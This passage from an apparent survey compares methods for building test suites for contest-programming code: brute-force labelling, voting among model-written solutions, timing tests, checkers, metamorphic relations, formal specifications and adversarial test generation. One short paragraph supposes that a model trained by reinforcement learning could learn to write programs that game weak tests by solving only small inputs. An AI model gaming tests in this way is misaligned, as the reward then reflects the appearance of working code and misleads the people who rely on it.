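He et al. put the practical limit at about ten cards per row. They estimate 7ⁿ combinations for rows of n cards, but the program loops over both rows, so the number can approach 7²ⁿ.

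The limit applies to the number of wildcards, since two rows of 200,000 ordinary letters give the program only one combination to check. The answer also matters because the program stops at the first match. If both rows consist entirely of wildcards, it turns them all into "a" and prints "Yes" at once, but it must try every combination before it can print "No". A labeller that skips slow inputs would therefore lose many tests that have a lot of wildcards and the answer "No".

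With brute force, computing time rather than the model's mistakes limits the size of the tests. How tight this limit is depends on the problem. In ABC301C, a hundred times as much computing time allows only two more wildcards. But the brute-force program for the river problem takes only 50 seconds for 100,000 readings, and the one for the cafeteria problem takes 100 seconds for the largest menus. These times are acceptable because each test needs labelling only once. The resulting tests would catch the slow programs, which have only a second or so in the contest. If the labeller had the same time limit as the contest, it could never produce a test that catches a program as slow as itself.

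In practice, researchers have kept inputs much smaller than limits on computing time require. He et al. told Claude to use small values so that the brute-force program wouldn't time out. For the cafeteria problem, Claude wrote a generator labelled "Maximum values case" that used 100 main dishes and 100 side dishes, with the comment "Using smaller values for practicality". Trying every pair takes 10,000 checks, or about a ten-thousandth of a second. The brute-force program could have computed the answer for a menu with 10,000 dishes of each kind in about one second.

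The labels seem to have been good, since the suites rejected 2.19% of correct programs, slightly fewer than ACECODER's filtered tests rejected on the same problems. To catch slow programs, He and colleagues added one large test that checks only the running time.

### Certifying outputs by vote

Voting allows larger inputs because the programs that vote can be fast. *rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft project, used voting to label tests for 1,565,632 problems that GPT-4o had created by varying existing contest problems. GPT-4o also wrote a generator and a validator for each problem, and the researchers ran the generators with size settings from 1 to 100,000.

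In a comparison over 1,000 problems, the sizes of the generators' inputs covered the whole range evenly. When GPT-4o wrote the inputs out itself, most were smaller than 100 and none exceeded 1,000. The prompt had asked for large inputs and had not asked for expected outputs, so the difficulty of working out answers can't easily explain the small sizes. The amount of text is a likelier reason, since the model had to write 50 inputs in one reply.

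To label the outputs, the researchers used a method they call mutual verification:

1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, writes 16 solutions to the problem.
2. All 16 run on the same set of at least 50 inputs of different sizes.
3. If at least 60% of the solutions (ten of the 16) print identical outputs on the entire set, the researchers accept both those outputs and the solutions that printed them.
4. Otherwise, they discard the problem.

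The threshold was lower for harder problems derived from Codeforces, at 40%, or seven solutions. This is less than a majority, so two groups of seven solutions with different outputs could both meet it.

Of the invented problems, 24% survived. The share was 33% for those based on AtCoder problems and 7% each for those based on LeetCode and International Olympiad in Informatics problems. Difficulty may explain the olympiad's low share, but it probably doesn't explain LeetCode's.

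The researchers measured the vote's accuracy on 64 existing problems with trusted solutions. Of 3,150 voted outputs, 96.8% were right. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs together, only 12.7% of its outputs were right, but the two figures come from different tests because GPT-4o chose its own inputs.

The number of fully correct suites depends on how the errors were spread. With about 49 inputs per problem, if errors at this rate were independent, only 20% of the suites would have no wrong labels (0.968⁴⁹). If the errors were concentrated in two or three problems, more than 95% of the suites could be fully correct. The errors were more likely concentrated, because a wrong program often fails on many inputs.

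These 64 problems were also public, and people had already tested their statements in contests. The vote was designed for invented problems, which may be ambiguous or impossible to solve, so it could do worse on them.

### One vote per input

*X-Coder*, also partly from Microsoft, takes a separate vote on each input. For an input x and solutions A₁ to Aₘ, the label is

label(x) = the most common output among A₁(x), …, Aₘ(x)

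An output can win with less than half the votes. The researchers then use half of the labelled tests to choose the best solution. They rank these tests by input file size and give the smallest quarter a weight of 1, the next two quarters weights of 2 and 3, and the largest quarter a weight of 4. The solution with the highest weighted score should also do best or nearly best on the other half of the tests.

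*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) gives a reason to vote on each input separately. If programs must give identical outputs on every input to be grouped together, one edge case can split a group of good programs. Voting on each input can also combine programs that are right on different inputs, so the labels can be correct even if no single program is. But the labels may combine incompatible readings of the problem, and then no program could pass every test. In *X-Coder*'s data, GPT-5 passed all the tests in one attempt on 67% of the problems, so at least those suites can be passed. Before measuring this, the researchers had removed the 36.9% of problems on which GPT-5 passed no tests.

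They measured the accuracy of the labels on 500 existing problems from TACO, with 20 tests each. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions.

| Solutions voting | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% |
| 8 | 94.73% |
| 16 | 95.13% |

With eight solutions, 5.27% of the labels were still wrong. The researchers call this a "false-positive rate", but it is not the share of bad programs accepted.

The reported error rate for solutions chosen with eight candidates is 7.85%, so they passed an average of 92.15% of the original tests. Only 85% passed every test for their problem, and the other 15% were wrong or too slow on at least one.

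People also checked 150 of the invented problems and judged the voted labels correct for 87.3%. Almost all the wrong labels (94%) came from problems that asked for a function but didn't say how to read input or print output, and whose tests ended up with empty expected outputs. Presumably the solutions defined the function and printed nothing, so they all agreed. Unanimous agreement is therefore not always evidence that a label is correct. The researchers added a rule that removes such tests.

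### Do wrong programs disagree?

Voting depends on an assumption that the *rStar-Coder* researchers state openly: wrong programs tend to make different mistakes, while correct ones give the same outputs. If the errors are independent, the method is extremely safe. Suppose each of 16 programs has a 70% chance of being right and a 10% chance of making one particular mistake, and the remaining mistakes are all different. The chance that at least ten programs make the same mistake is

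C(16, 10) × 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁶ + … ≈ 0.00000045

where C(16, 10) = 8,008 is the number of ways to choose ten programs from 16. That is less than one in two million. The chance that at least ten programs are right is 82%.

Now suppose the mistake comes from a misleading sentence that appears in one problem out of eight. In those problems, each program has an 80% chance of misreading the sentence, and none is right. In the others, each program has an 80% chance of being right, and none makes that mistake. Averaged over all the problems, a program still has a 70% chance of being right and a 10% chance of making the mistake.

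| | Independent mistakes | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are right, on average | 70% | 70% |
| Programs that make the common mistake, on average | 10% | 10% |
| Problems accepted with right outputs | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| Problems accepted with wrong outputs | under 0.0001% | 12.2% |

With the shared misreading, one in eight accepted problems has wrong outputs, the same proportion as before the vote. Adding more programs wouldn't help, because most of them would contain the same misreading. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) represents shared errors similarly, using a hidden bias that is either present or absent. When present, it makes many models likely to give the same wrong answer.

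Requiring agreement on 50 inputs doesn't solve this either. Ten river programs that all subtract the lowest level from the highest print identical outputs on every input of any size, so the vote would accept both the programs and their wrong outputs. Extra inputs mainly help when programs with different mistakes happen to agree on some inputs but not others.

The *X-Coder* measurements suggest that shared errors are common. If every program had the same independent chance of error on every input, an error rate of 14.4% would explain the result with four solutions. This assumes that wrong outputs always match and that a coin toss settles ties. Here is what would happen with more solutions:

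| Solutions voting | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.61% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 5.27% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 4.87% | 0.05% |

Quadrupling the number of solutions removed only about one in eight of the wrong labels. If the solutions erred independently, it should have removed nearly all of them, so most of the remaining errors must come from problems or inputs where the solutions tend to go wrong together. Some may instead come from the comparison with the stored answers. If a TACO problem has several right answers, the vote may choose one that differs from the stored answer and is therefore counted as wrong.

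The researchers also tested whether mixing models helps. Four DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave 89.91% correct labels, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B gave 92.55%, or about a quarter fewer wrong labels. Four from each gave 92.94%. The improvement fits the idea that each model has its own habitual mistakes. But Qwen3-235B may simply have been more accurate, and the researchers didn't test a vote with Qwen solutions alone, which could have ruled this out. They also don't explain why four DeepSeek-R1 solutions did worse here than in the earlier test, where they gave 94.39%.

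*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives a Codeforces problem, 1999D, in which the most common program is wrong and outvotes the correct one. It also notes that voting does worse when a problem has several right answers. If 60% of the programs are right but split equally between three acceptable outputs, each output gets 20% of the votes, and a wrong output shared by 25% wins. An output checker can't easily fix this, because it may not recognise that the programs agree in substance.

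Models also make the same mistakes outside code. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Programs can be wrong in far more ways than multiple-choice answers, so agreement between programs should be better evidence of correctness, though weaker than if their errors were independent.

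### When most of the voters are slow

Voting can also fail when every program is correct. Suppose ten of 16 programs for the river problem compare every pair of days and six use a single pass. They all agree on small inputs. On the flat river with 100,000 readings, the ten slow programs time out. The outcome depends on how the vote treats a time-out:

| Treatment of a time-out | Agreement on the whole set | A vote on each input |
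|---|---|---|
| It counts as an output | The ten slow programs agree, and the large test gets no usable label | "Time-out" wins by ten votes to six |
| It counts as a failure to agree or an abstention | No group reaches ten, and the problem disappears | The six fast programs supply the right label |
| The input is dropped | All 16 agree, but only small tests remain | Only small tests remain |

Only one of the six outcomes keeps the large test with the right label. In the other five, the large test is useless or missing, or the whole problem is dropped. Lowering the threshold to 40% wouldn't keep the problem, because six of 16 is only 37.5%.

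The code printed in *rStar-Coder* returns the word "Exception" and a failure flag when a program runs out of time, but the paper doesn't explain how they affect the vote. *X-Coder* gives no rule for time-outs either. It gives extra weight to large inputs, which favours fast programs, but only when choosing the best solution, after the labels are fixed.

The papers also don't report accuracy by input size. The 96.8% in *rStar-Coder* probably includes large inputs, since its generators went up to 100,000. *X-Coder*'s figures come from TACO tests, many of which are small, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy on large inputs. In a separate comparison on CodeContests problems, *X-Coder*'s solutions agreed less often on inputs made by generator programs than on inputs a model had written out (78.8% against 82.0%). *X-Coder* interprets this as a sign that the generator programs' tests reveal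 more bugs, but time-outs on larger inputs could also lower agreement.

A simple remedy is to give the voting programs much more time than the contest allows. The ten slow river programs would each finish in 50 seconds and confirm the output of the six fast ones. This would take a lot of processor time at scale. *X-Coder* needed about 24 million program runs to label and check its data, and if even one run in a hundred took 50 seconds, those runs alone would take one processor more than four months. Extra time also doesn't help much with programs that take exponential time, as the wildcard problem shows.

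## Testing large inputs without knowing the right answer

A large input can reveal that a program is too slow even when the expected output is unknown. A program that exceeds the time limit fails whatever the right answer is, so a speed test needs only a valid input and a way to measure running time.

### Ten small tests and one large one

He et al. used this idea in a version of HARDTESTGEN for problems without trusted solutions. This version uses ten small edge cases, with expected outputs from Claude's brute-force program, and one input at the problem's upper limits. A program passes this eleventh test if it prints anything before time runs out.

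For the cafeteria problem, the eleventh test has 100,000 main dishes, 100,000 side dishes and 100,000 refused pairs. The program that checks every pair fails this test, although it passed all 16 of ACECODER's tests. He et al. report that the eleven tests gave the correct verdict on every submission to this problem.

They also compared the two methods on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs for each:

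| Method | Bad programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ACECODER | 32.49% | 2.59% |
| HARDTESTGEN without trusted solutions | 17.67% | 2.19% |

Claude 3.5 wrote the tests in both cases, but the comparison doesn't show how much the timing test contributed, because the small tests differ too. In HARDTESTGEN, a program rather than the model computes the outputs, and the model is prompted for inputs that break correct-looking programs.

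Slow programs made up 30.0% of the models' failures in He and colleagues' main experiment. If the share was similar here, catching half of them could explain the whole drop of 14.8 points. Better edge cases could also explain it. Running the ten small tests alone, or adding the large test to ACECODER's suites, would have separated the two effects.

A large test can also make correct programs time out, as happened with Fools and Roads. Such timeouts can't have been common here, since all eleven tests together rejected only 2.19% of correct programs.

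A single large input will also miss programs that are slow only on a particular structure, such as the walking program.

### What the clock misses

Suppose the river problem asked how many pairs of days had the same level. A fast C++ program can keep a tally of the levels it has read so far:

```
int pairs = 0;
for (int level : levels) {
    pairs += seen[level];
    seen[level]++;
}
```

An `int` usually holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. With 65,536 readings there are at most 2,147,450,880 pairs, so the program is right on every input up to that size. On the flat river with 100,000 readings, the answer is 4,999,950,000, but the count typically wraps around and the program prints 704,982,704. It passes every small test, and it finishes in about a millisecond, so it passes the timing test too. Checking that the output is plausible wouldn't catch the error, because 704,982,704 is a possible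 number of pairs.

Memory errors can also go undetected. A program that sets aside too little memory may crash before it prints anything and fail the test, but it may also overwrite some of its own data and print a wrong number.

A program could even be designed to pass by using brute force for up to 1,000 readings and printing 0 for anything longer. It would earn the full reward in reinforcement learning, so a model might learn to write programs that don't try to solve large inputs. He and colleagues used these tests only to judge existing programs, not to train a model.

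Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, treat wrong answers at scale and slowness as separate targets. One of their strategies produces large random inputs and extreme values, to cause overflow, rounding errors and access outside an array. Another builds structures that make slow programs time out. A third covers small inputs exhaustively. A reference solution supplies the outputs. They tested the suites on model-written programs for 720 recent Codeforces problems, leaving out one strategy at a time:

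| Tests | Bad programs accepted |
|---|---|
| All three strategies | 1.3% |
| Without exhaustive small inputs | 1.7% |
| Without random and extreme inputs | 1.6% |
| Without inputs aimed at slow programs | 1.4% |

The margins of error are about 0.2 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. The strategies also overlap, since a large random input can catch many slow programs.

An easy way to improve a timing test is to choose a large input with an obvious answer. The cafeteria test already uses such an input. Its generator draws every price at random from 999,999,000 to 1,000,000,000 yen, so about 100 main dishes and 100 side dishes cost exactly a billion yen. The cafeteria refuses only one pair in 100,000, so the answer is almost certainly 2,000,000,000 yen, and the test could have checked for it. That check would catch a program that prints 0, but not one that ignores the refused pairs.

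### Checking an answer directly

Some outputs are easy to check without a stored correct answer. Codeforces problem 1096A gives two numbers, l and r, and asks for two different numbers from l to r, the second a multiple of the first. For 3 and 10, both "3 6" and "5 10" are right. The numbers can be as large as 998,244,353, and one input can contain 1,000 such questions.

The output checker that GPT-4o wrote for HARDTESTGEN confirms that each line has two different numbers within the range and that the first divides the second. It never uses the stored answer, so it would work without a trusted solution. Its running time barely depends on the size of the numbers.

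This works when the output has properties a program can test, such as a pair of numbers or a route. It is less useful when the output is only a claim. One example in the HARDTESTGEN prompt gives a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which only some links have a direction. The program must give the remaining links a direction without creating a cycle, or print "NO" if that is impossible. A checker can confirm that a proposed graph uses the right links and has no cycles. But a "NO" gives the checker nothing to verify, so the prompt has it rely on the stored answer in that case.

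Two methods partly make up for the lack of a stored answer. First, if any program prints a valid graph, every program that printed "NO" for the same input is wrong. Second, the generator can start with a graph that has no cycles and remove the directions from some of its edges, which guarantees that a solution exists.

Problems that ask for the best answer are even harder to check. If a program for the original river problem also printed the two days, a checker could confirm that the rise between them was real, but it would have to solve the problem itself to confirm that no other rise was larger.

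He, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierSmith*, deliberately create problems where nobody can efficiently prove that an answer is the best. They give the example of assigning jobs to machines in a data centre, where it is easy to check that a schedule is allowed but infeasible to prove that it is optimal. Their checkers therefore give a score instead of a verdict, by comparing each answer with a baseline. When lower costs are better, the formula is

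score = max(0, (baseline cost − program's cost) / baseline cost)

when the program improves on the baseline, and 0 otherwise. A schedule that takes 150 minutes against a baseline of 200 scores 0.25. This is enough to rank programs, but a good score doesn't mean that the answer is the best possible.

A checker can wrongly accept invalid outputs or reject valid ones. *CodeHacker* has a model try to construct outputs that expose either fault. Studies differ on which fault is more common. Wang and colleagues found that their model's checkers failed mostly on problems with several right answers, and more often by rejecting correct outputs than by accepting wrong ones. In *Klear-CodeTest*, repairs to the checkers mainly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable error tolerances, which reduced the share of wrong outputs accepted.

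Zhou and colleagues have a model write three checkers and 40 cases, each with a proposed output and the correct verdict on it. They keep the checker that gets the most cases right. This should remove careless mistakes, but the same model writes the cases, so a misreading of the problem could affect both the checkers and the cases.

### Comparing two runs

A test can also compare a program's outputs on two related inputs, a method called metamorphic testing that T. Y. Chen and others proposed in 1998. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, runs the program on both versions, and reports a failure if the outputs don't have the expected relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one such relation can be used to test a program on any number of generated inputs, none of which needs a known answer.

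The levels 200, 100, 500, 300, 400 got past both careless river programs earlier. Here are three changes that should leave the largest rise as it was:

| Input | Correct program | Neighbouring days only | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Every level raised by 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| A final day added at level 0 | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| Halfway levels inserted between neighbours | 400 | 200 | 400 |

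The second change exposes one careless program and the third exposes the other, without anyone needing to know that the answer is 400. The first change exposes neither. All three also work on tens of thousands of readings. However, a program that always prints 0 satisfies all three relations, so such tests can't replace tests with expected outputs.

A relation can also connect a small input to a large one. Repeating each of the five readings 20,000 times gives 100,000 readings, and the largest rise is still 400. The small input already gives the answer, so the large test doesn't require running the brute-force program, which would take 50 seconds.

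The same change exposes the program that counts pairs of days with equal levels. Suppose n readings contain p such pairs, and the tester repeats each reading k times. Each original pair becomes k² pairs, and the copies of each reading form another k(k − 1)/2 pairs among themselves:

new count = k²p + n × k(k − 1)/2

Five equal readings contain 10 pairs. If each reading is repeated k = 20,000 times, the new count should be 4,000,000,000 + 999,950,000 = 4,999,950,000. The program prints 10 for the small input and 704,982,704 for the large one, so it fails the test.

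The method suits problems where someone can predict how a change to the input affects the answer without solving the problem. But the prediction may be wrong. For example, reversing the order of the days changes the largest rise from 100 to 0 when the levels are 100, 200. A test that assumes the answer stays the same would reject every correct program.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) says the method's lasting weakness is where its relations come from, because people usually guess them, extract them from data or crowdsource them. It argues that optimisation is a rare exception, because mathematics supplies relations that are certain to hold. In the cafeteria problem, for example, refusing one more pair can never raise the price of the most expensive meal. But even a relation that is certain to hold can catch few bugs. This one would not catch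 a program that ignores the refused pairs altogether.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification states exactly what counts as a right answer, without giving a method for finding it. For the original river problem, it could consist of two conditions on the result, which must be at least 0:

- No later level exceeds an earlier one by more than the result.
- The result is 0, or some later level exceeds an earlier one by exactly that amount.

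*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) provides specifications for 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, along with Rust programs and proofs that the programs meet the specifications. A tool called Verus checks the proofs. A proof covers every permitted input, so nobody has to choose a test size. Verus also checks for arithmetic overflow, so it should reject the program that counts pairs in an `int`.

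The specification can also serve as an output checker. Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, which turns the specification's output conditions into a program that can test any proposed answer. It worked for 854 of the 1,006 problems. Such a checker doesn't need a stored answer, but it may be slow. For the river problem, the obvious way to check the first condition is to compare every pair of days, which takes as long as brute force.

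Specifications of this kind also leave out running time. The brute-force river program could be proved to meet both conditions. Xie and colleagues therefore also run model-written programs on tests with a one-second limit. When models had only the ordinary problem description, time-outs were negligible. When they also had the specification, Claude Opus 4.7 timed out on 42 of the 1,006 problems and GPT-5.5 on 24. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models turned conditions about all the items directly into code instead of looking for an efficient method.

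Many problems don't fit this approach yet. Of 3,654 candidates, Xie and colleagues excluded 2,294 at the start, mostly because Verus doesn't support features the solutions need, such as decimal arithmetic or certain data structures. They dropped another 354 because they couldn't complete a proof in the time allowed. Almost half of those required a proof that a method finds the best possible answer. The remaining problems are easier on average than the original set.

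Specifications can be wrong too. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of theirs (13.1%). To find conditions that were too weak, they ran the Post2Exe checkers on a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem, which exposed 60 faulty specifications. One was for LeetCode problem 34, which asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if it is absent. The specification accepted −9 and −8 because it didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0.

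Reviewers found another fault in the specification for LeetCode 1276, in which a program must find how many burgers of each of two kinds would use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. If no combination works, the program should return an empty list. The specification checked the output against the supplies only when the program returned two numbers, so a program that always returned an empty list would still meet it.

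Models write correct specifications less reliably than correct code. In single attempts, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 97.51% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.16%. Given a correct program and specification, it completed the proof 13.82% of the time. On a sample of 200 problems, it completed 48.5% of the proofs after up to ten rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

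When a model writes both the specification and the proof, a valid proof may show very little about the program. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program for LeetCode 34 and proved that it met the specification, but the specification's only requirement for the output was that it contain two numbers. A program that always returned −1 and −1 would also have met it.

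## Tests aimed at known faulty programs

A test writer who already has a wrong or slow program can read it to find an input that makes it fail, instead of guessing how programs might fail. The walking program, for example, passes almost any random row of 100,000 squares. But its inner loop stops as soon as the height goes up, so a reader of the code can see that a row with no rises will keep it running. The tester can also run the program on each candidate input and discard the ones it passes.

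People already write tests aimed at particular programs on Codeforces. *Codehacks* (2025) describes how contestants can "hack" a rival's submission during a contest by supplying an input that breaks it. They gain points if the hack succeeds and lose points if it fails.

*CodeHacker* describes an automated version, in which an attack counts only if the input is valid, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. The last condition rules out tests that are valid but too easy to make the program fail. Luo and colleagues warn that a method can raise its share of valid tests by writing many easy ones.

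The trusted solution also supplies the expected output. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a model reads a candidate program and writes both the input and the output itself, much as in UTGen. Of 1,039 such tests for APPS problems, 75.6% had the right output.

### Breaking a given program

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, introduced a benchmark called TestCase-Eval. It has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 incorrect human submissions. In the first task, the model sees only the problem and writes up to 20 test inputs. Its score is

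coverage = incorrect programs caught by at least one input / all incorrect programs

In the second task, the model also sees one faulty program and gets one attempt to write an input that makes it fail. Two experienced contestants did both tasks for 20 of the problems. The last two columns divide the second task's results by type of fault.

| | One input, program unseen | 20 inputs, program unseen | One input, program seen | Wrong answers exposed | Slow programs exposed |
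|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% | 52.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% | 48.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 90.9% | 34.3% | 36.5% | 27.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.4% | 65.3% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 27.7% |

With 20 inputs, Qwen3-32B caught nearly as many faulty programs as the experts. But the experts did far better when they could read the program, and most models did not. Sixteen of the 19 models scored lower with the program in view than with a single input written without it. This suggests that the models gained little from reading the code. It doesn't prove that reading the code hurt them, because the second task uses a selected subset of the programs, which may be harder.

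Every model exposed fewer slow programs than wrong ones, and the models that were best at exposing wrong answers had no advantage with slow programs. One likely reason is that the task requires the input itself rather than a program that generates it, so a model would have to write out a large input in full. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the benchmark to test whether models can expose slow programs.

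TCGBench, a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, does require models to write generators, programs that produce test inputs. It has 208 problems from Chinese school contests and standard algorithm exercises. Each problem comes with five faulty programs written by people, all of which passed at least 60% of the contest site's tests but not all. In the first task, the model writes a generator for valid inputs. Cao and colleagues run it ten times and count an input as valid if at least five correct programs agree on the answer and finish within ten seconds. In the second task, the model writes a generator whose inputs are meant to make one of the faulty programs fail.

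Each model makes ten attempts. If c of them succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed is

success@k = 1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k)

With six successes in ten attempts, success@1 is 60% and success@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%. Most models scored above 70% with one attempt at writing a valid generator, but most scored below 60% when the generator had to target a given program.

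Six students with at least three years of contest experience did the same tasks, with 15 minutes for each generator. OpenAI's o1 beat them at writing valid generators when it had five or more attempts, but the models were well behind the students at breaking programs. Cao and colleagues had kept only problems that o1-mini solved at the first attempt, so at least that model wasn't held back by being unable to solve them.

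TCGBench doesn't report slow programs separately. Because the instructions fix N at its maximum, any valid generator would make a program like the one that compares every pair of river readings fail.

The models in both benchmarks date from 2023 to spring 2025. Newer models do better in the CodeHacker experiments described below, where the best one broke 64.8% of its targets, but those experiments used different programs and allowed several attempts at each. In UOJ-Bench, a newer benchmark, the easy targets scored at least 60 points but failed the standard tests, while the hard targets passed those tests but were later hacked by another user (Deng and colleagues).

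### Attacking the judge before the program

CodeHacker begins by looking for faults in its own tools, because a bad validator or output checker could make a failed attack look successful.

1. A model writes a validator and tries to fool it, either with an invalid input that it should reject or with an unusual valid one that it should accept. Each success leads to a revision, until several attempts in a row have failed.
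2. The model attacks the output checker in the same way, with wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that look odd. To avoid errors of its own, it uses only tiny inputs and explains its reasoning, which a second model reviews.
3. The model reads the target program and runs it on small inputs to test its suspicions. It can also use Python to work out how many steps the program would take in the worst case, or whether a number would overflow.
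4. It writes C++ generators for the attack. Some produce inputs of extreme size or structure, and others aim at the particular flaw it suspects.
5. If the target survives, the model revises the attack, for up to five rounds.

People had to repair the validator or checker for fewer than 5% of the problems.

A faulty validator can make large tests reject correct programs. Codeforces problem 177C2 describes a network of up to 2,000 people with at most 100,000 pairs of friends. Before it was repaired, the problem's validator in CodeContests+ allowed every possible pair, or about two million. A correct program designed for 100,000 pairs could time out on an input that large.

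A separate generator attacks programs that compare strings by their hashes, which are numbers calculated from the text. Such a program gives a wrong answer if two different strings have the same hash. With M possible hashes, about 1.18 × √M random strings have an even chance of including two with the same hash. For four billion hashes, that is about 75,000 strings. The generator can search for a pair in advance and put just those two strings in the test. Only about 0.4% of the submissions required this attack, but it broke all of those.

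*CodeHacker* reports results for C++ submissions to 2,000 problems from CodeContests+. The judge compares outputs exactly for half of the problems, and the other half need an output checker. Both rows of the table use the repaired tools, so the difference between them comes from the added tests.

| Tests | Bad programs rejected, exact comparison | Bad programs rejected, output checker | Correct programs accepted, exact comparison | Correct programs accepted, output checker |
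|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 85.72% | 84.04% | 96.02% | 96.62% |
| With CodeHacker's tests added | 96.31% | 96.05% | 95.86% | 96.38% |

CodeHacker's added tests caught about three-quarters of the bad programs that CodeContests+ had accepted, and they rejected very few additional correct ones. However, CodeHacker generated tests to break programs that the older tests had wrongly accepted, and the same programs seem to count towards these rates. The gain therefore measures how many known bad programs CodeHacker could break, and its tests may catch a smaller share of new ones.

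The effect on other models' scores is better evidence, because the tests came from attempts to break contest submissions, not those models' programs. With the new tests, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and the score of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. The new tests rejected about 2% of the DeepSeek programs and 7% of the Qwen programs that had passed before. Most of the rejected programs were probably faulty, because the new tests rejected few correct submissions.

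DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its targets with reasoning and 23.8% without it. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%, which fell to 46.6% when it couldn't revise failed attacks and to 50.1% without the generator for extreme inputs. The second drop may understate the importance of large inputs, since the other generators can produce them too. *CodeHacker* doesn't separate time-outs from wrong answers, and it lists time and memory failures as a remaining weakness.

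### Revising a generator against many programs

CodeHacker writes tests for one program at a time, while Cai and colleagues improve one test generator per problem, using all the submissions they have for it, on average 309 correct and 594 incorrect. GPT-5 writes the generator and the commands that run it, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system runs every submission on the tests and sends the wrong verdicts to GPT-5, which edits the parts of the generator that seem responsible. The process stops when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the incorrect ones, or after three rounds.

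| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.18% | 81.52% |
| CodeContests+, about 25 tests per problem | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests+, about 97 tests per problem | 83.84% | 89.35% |
| CodeContests-O, before any feedback | 86.04% | 89.42% |
| CodeContests-O, after one round | 89.20% | 89.62% |
| CodeContests-O, after three rounds (about 40 tests) | 89.37% | 90.89% |

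The feedback removed about a quarter of the wrongful rejections, almost all of them in the first round, but only one in seven of the wrongful acceptances. GPT-5's first attempt was already as good at rejecting bad programs as the largest version of CodeContests+, so much of the advantage over the older collections may come from a stronger model writing the generators. The 9.37-point gain in rejecting incorrect programs given in the abstract is over the original CodeContests. The gain over the largest version of CodeContests+ is 1.54 points.

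Cai and colleagues measured these rates on the same pools of submissions that guided the revisions, so the gain might be smaller on new programs. They also don't report time-outs separately.

The loop also depends on the contest site's verdicts being right. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* points out that if a new test exposes a bug in an accepted submission, the system treats the test as the mistake and tries to repair it. It could do the same to a good large test because one accepted submission is slow on an input that the official tests lack.

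CodeHacker's 96% can't be compared directly with the 91% for CodeContests-O, because the two studies report different results even for the same tests. HARDTESTS accepts 98.3% of correct programs on exact-output problems in the CodeHacker comparison, but 68.1% in the comparison by Cai and colleagues. CodeHacker removed invalid inputs first, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Keeping tests that defeat different programs

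Writing tests to break many faulty programs can produce hundreds of tests that all find the same bug. RobustTests, the August 2026 method from *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, selects tests by which faulty programs fail them.

A model writes faulty solutions to a problem. The method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, and drops any that repeat another's pattern of passes and failures. It then shows the model several of these programs at once and asks for tests that at least one of them will fail. The validator checks the inputs, and a reference solution recomputes the outputs. Each test then gets a row of ones and zeros that records which faulty programs fail it. The K-means algorithm groups tests with similar rows, and the method takes tests from each group in turn.

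Suppose a model writes 40 tests for the river problem. Thirty defeat only the program that compares neighbouring days, and nine defeat only the one that subtracts the lowest level from the highest. The last test, a flat river with 100,000 readings, defeats only the slow program. If the suite has room for ten tests, choosing them at random keeps the flat-river test one time in four, while taking tests from the three groups in turn always keeps it. A filter that relies on a slow proxy solution would delete this test first.

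However, the slow program has to be in the pool of faulty programs. If the existing tests are all small, a slow program passes them all and is left out as correct. The large test then defeats nothing in the pool, so the method discards it. RobustTests starts from CodeContests+, whose generators can produce full-size inputs, so it should admit at least some slow programs. If it started from a suite like the one ACECODER produced for the cafeteria problem, it would admit no program whose only fault was slowness.

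The researchers measure how evenly their tests are spread over different patterns of failing programs, and RobustTests scores 7% higher than CodeContests+. They don't report how many bad programs the tests catch. In the training runs described earlier, leaving out the selection step lowered the score by about one point, roughly as much as leaving out the new tests.

### Strong tests without a target

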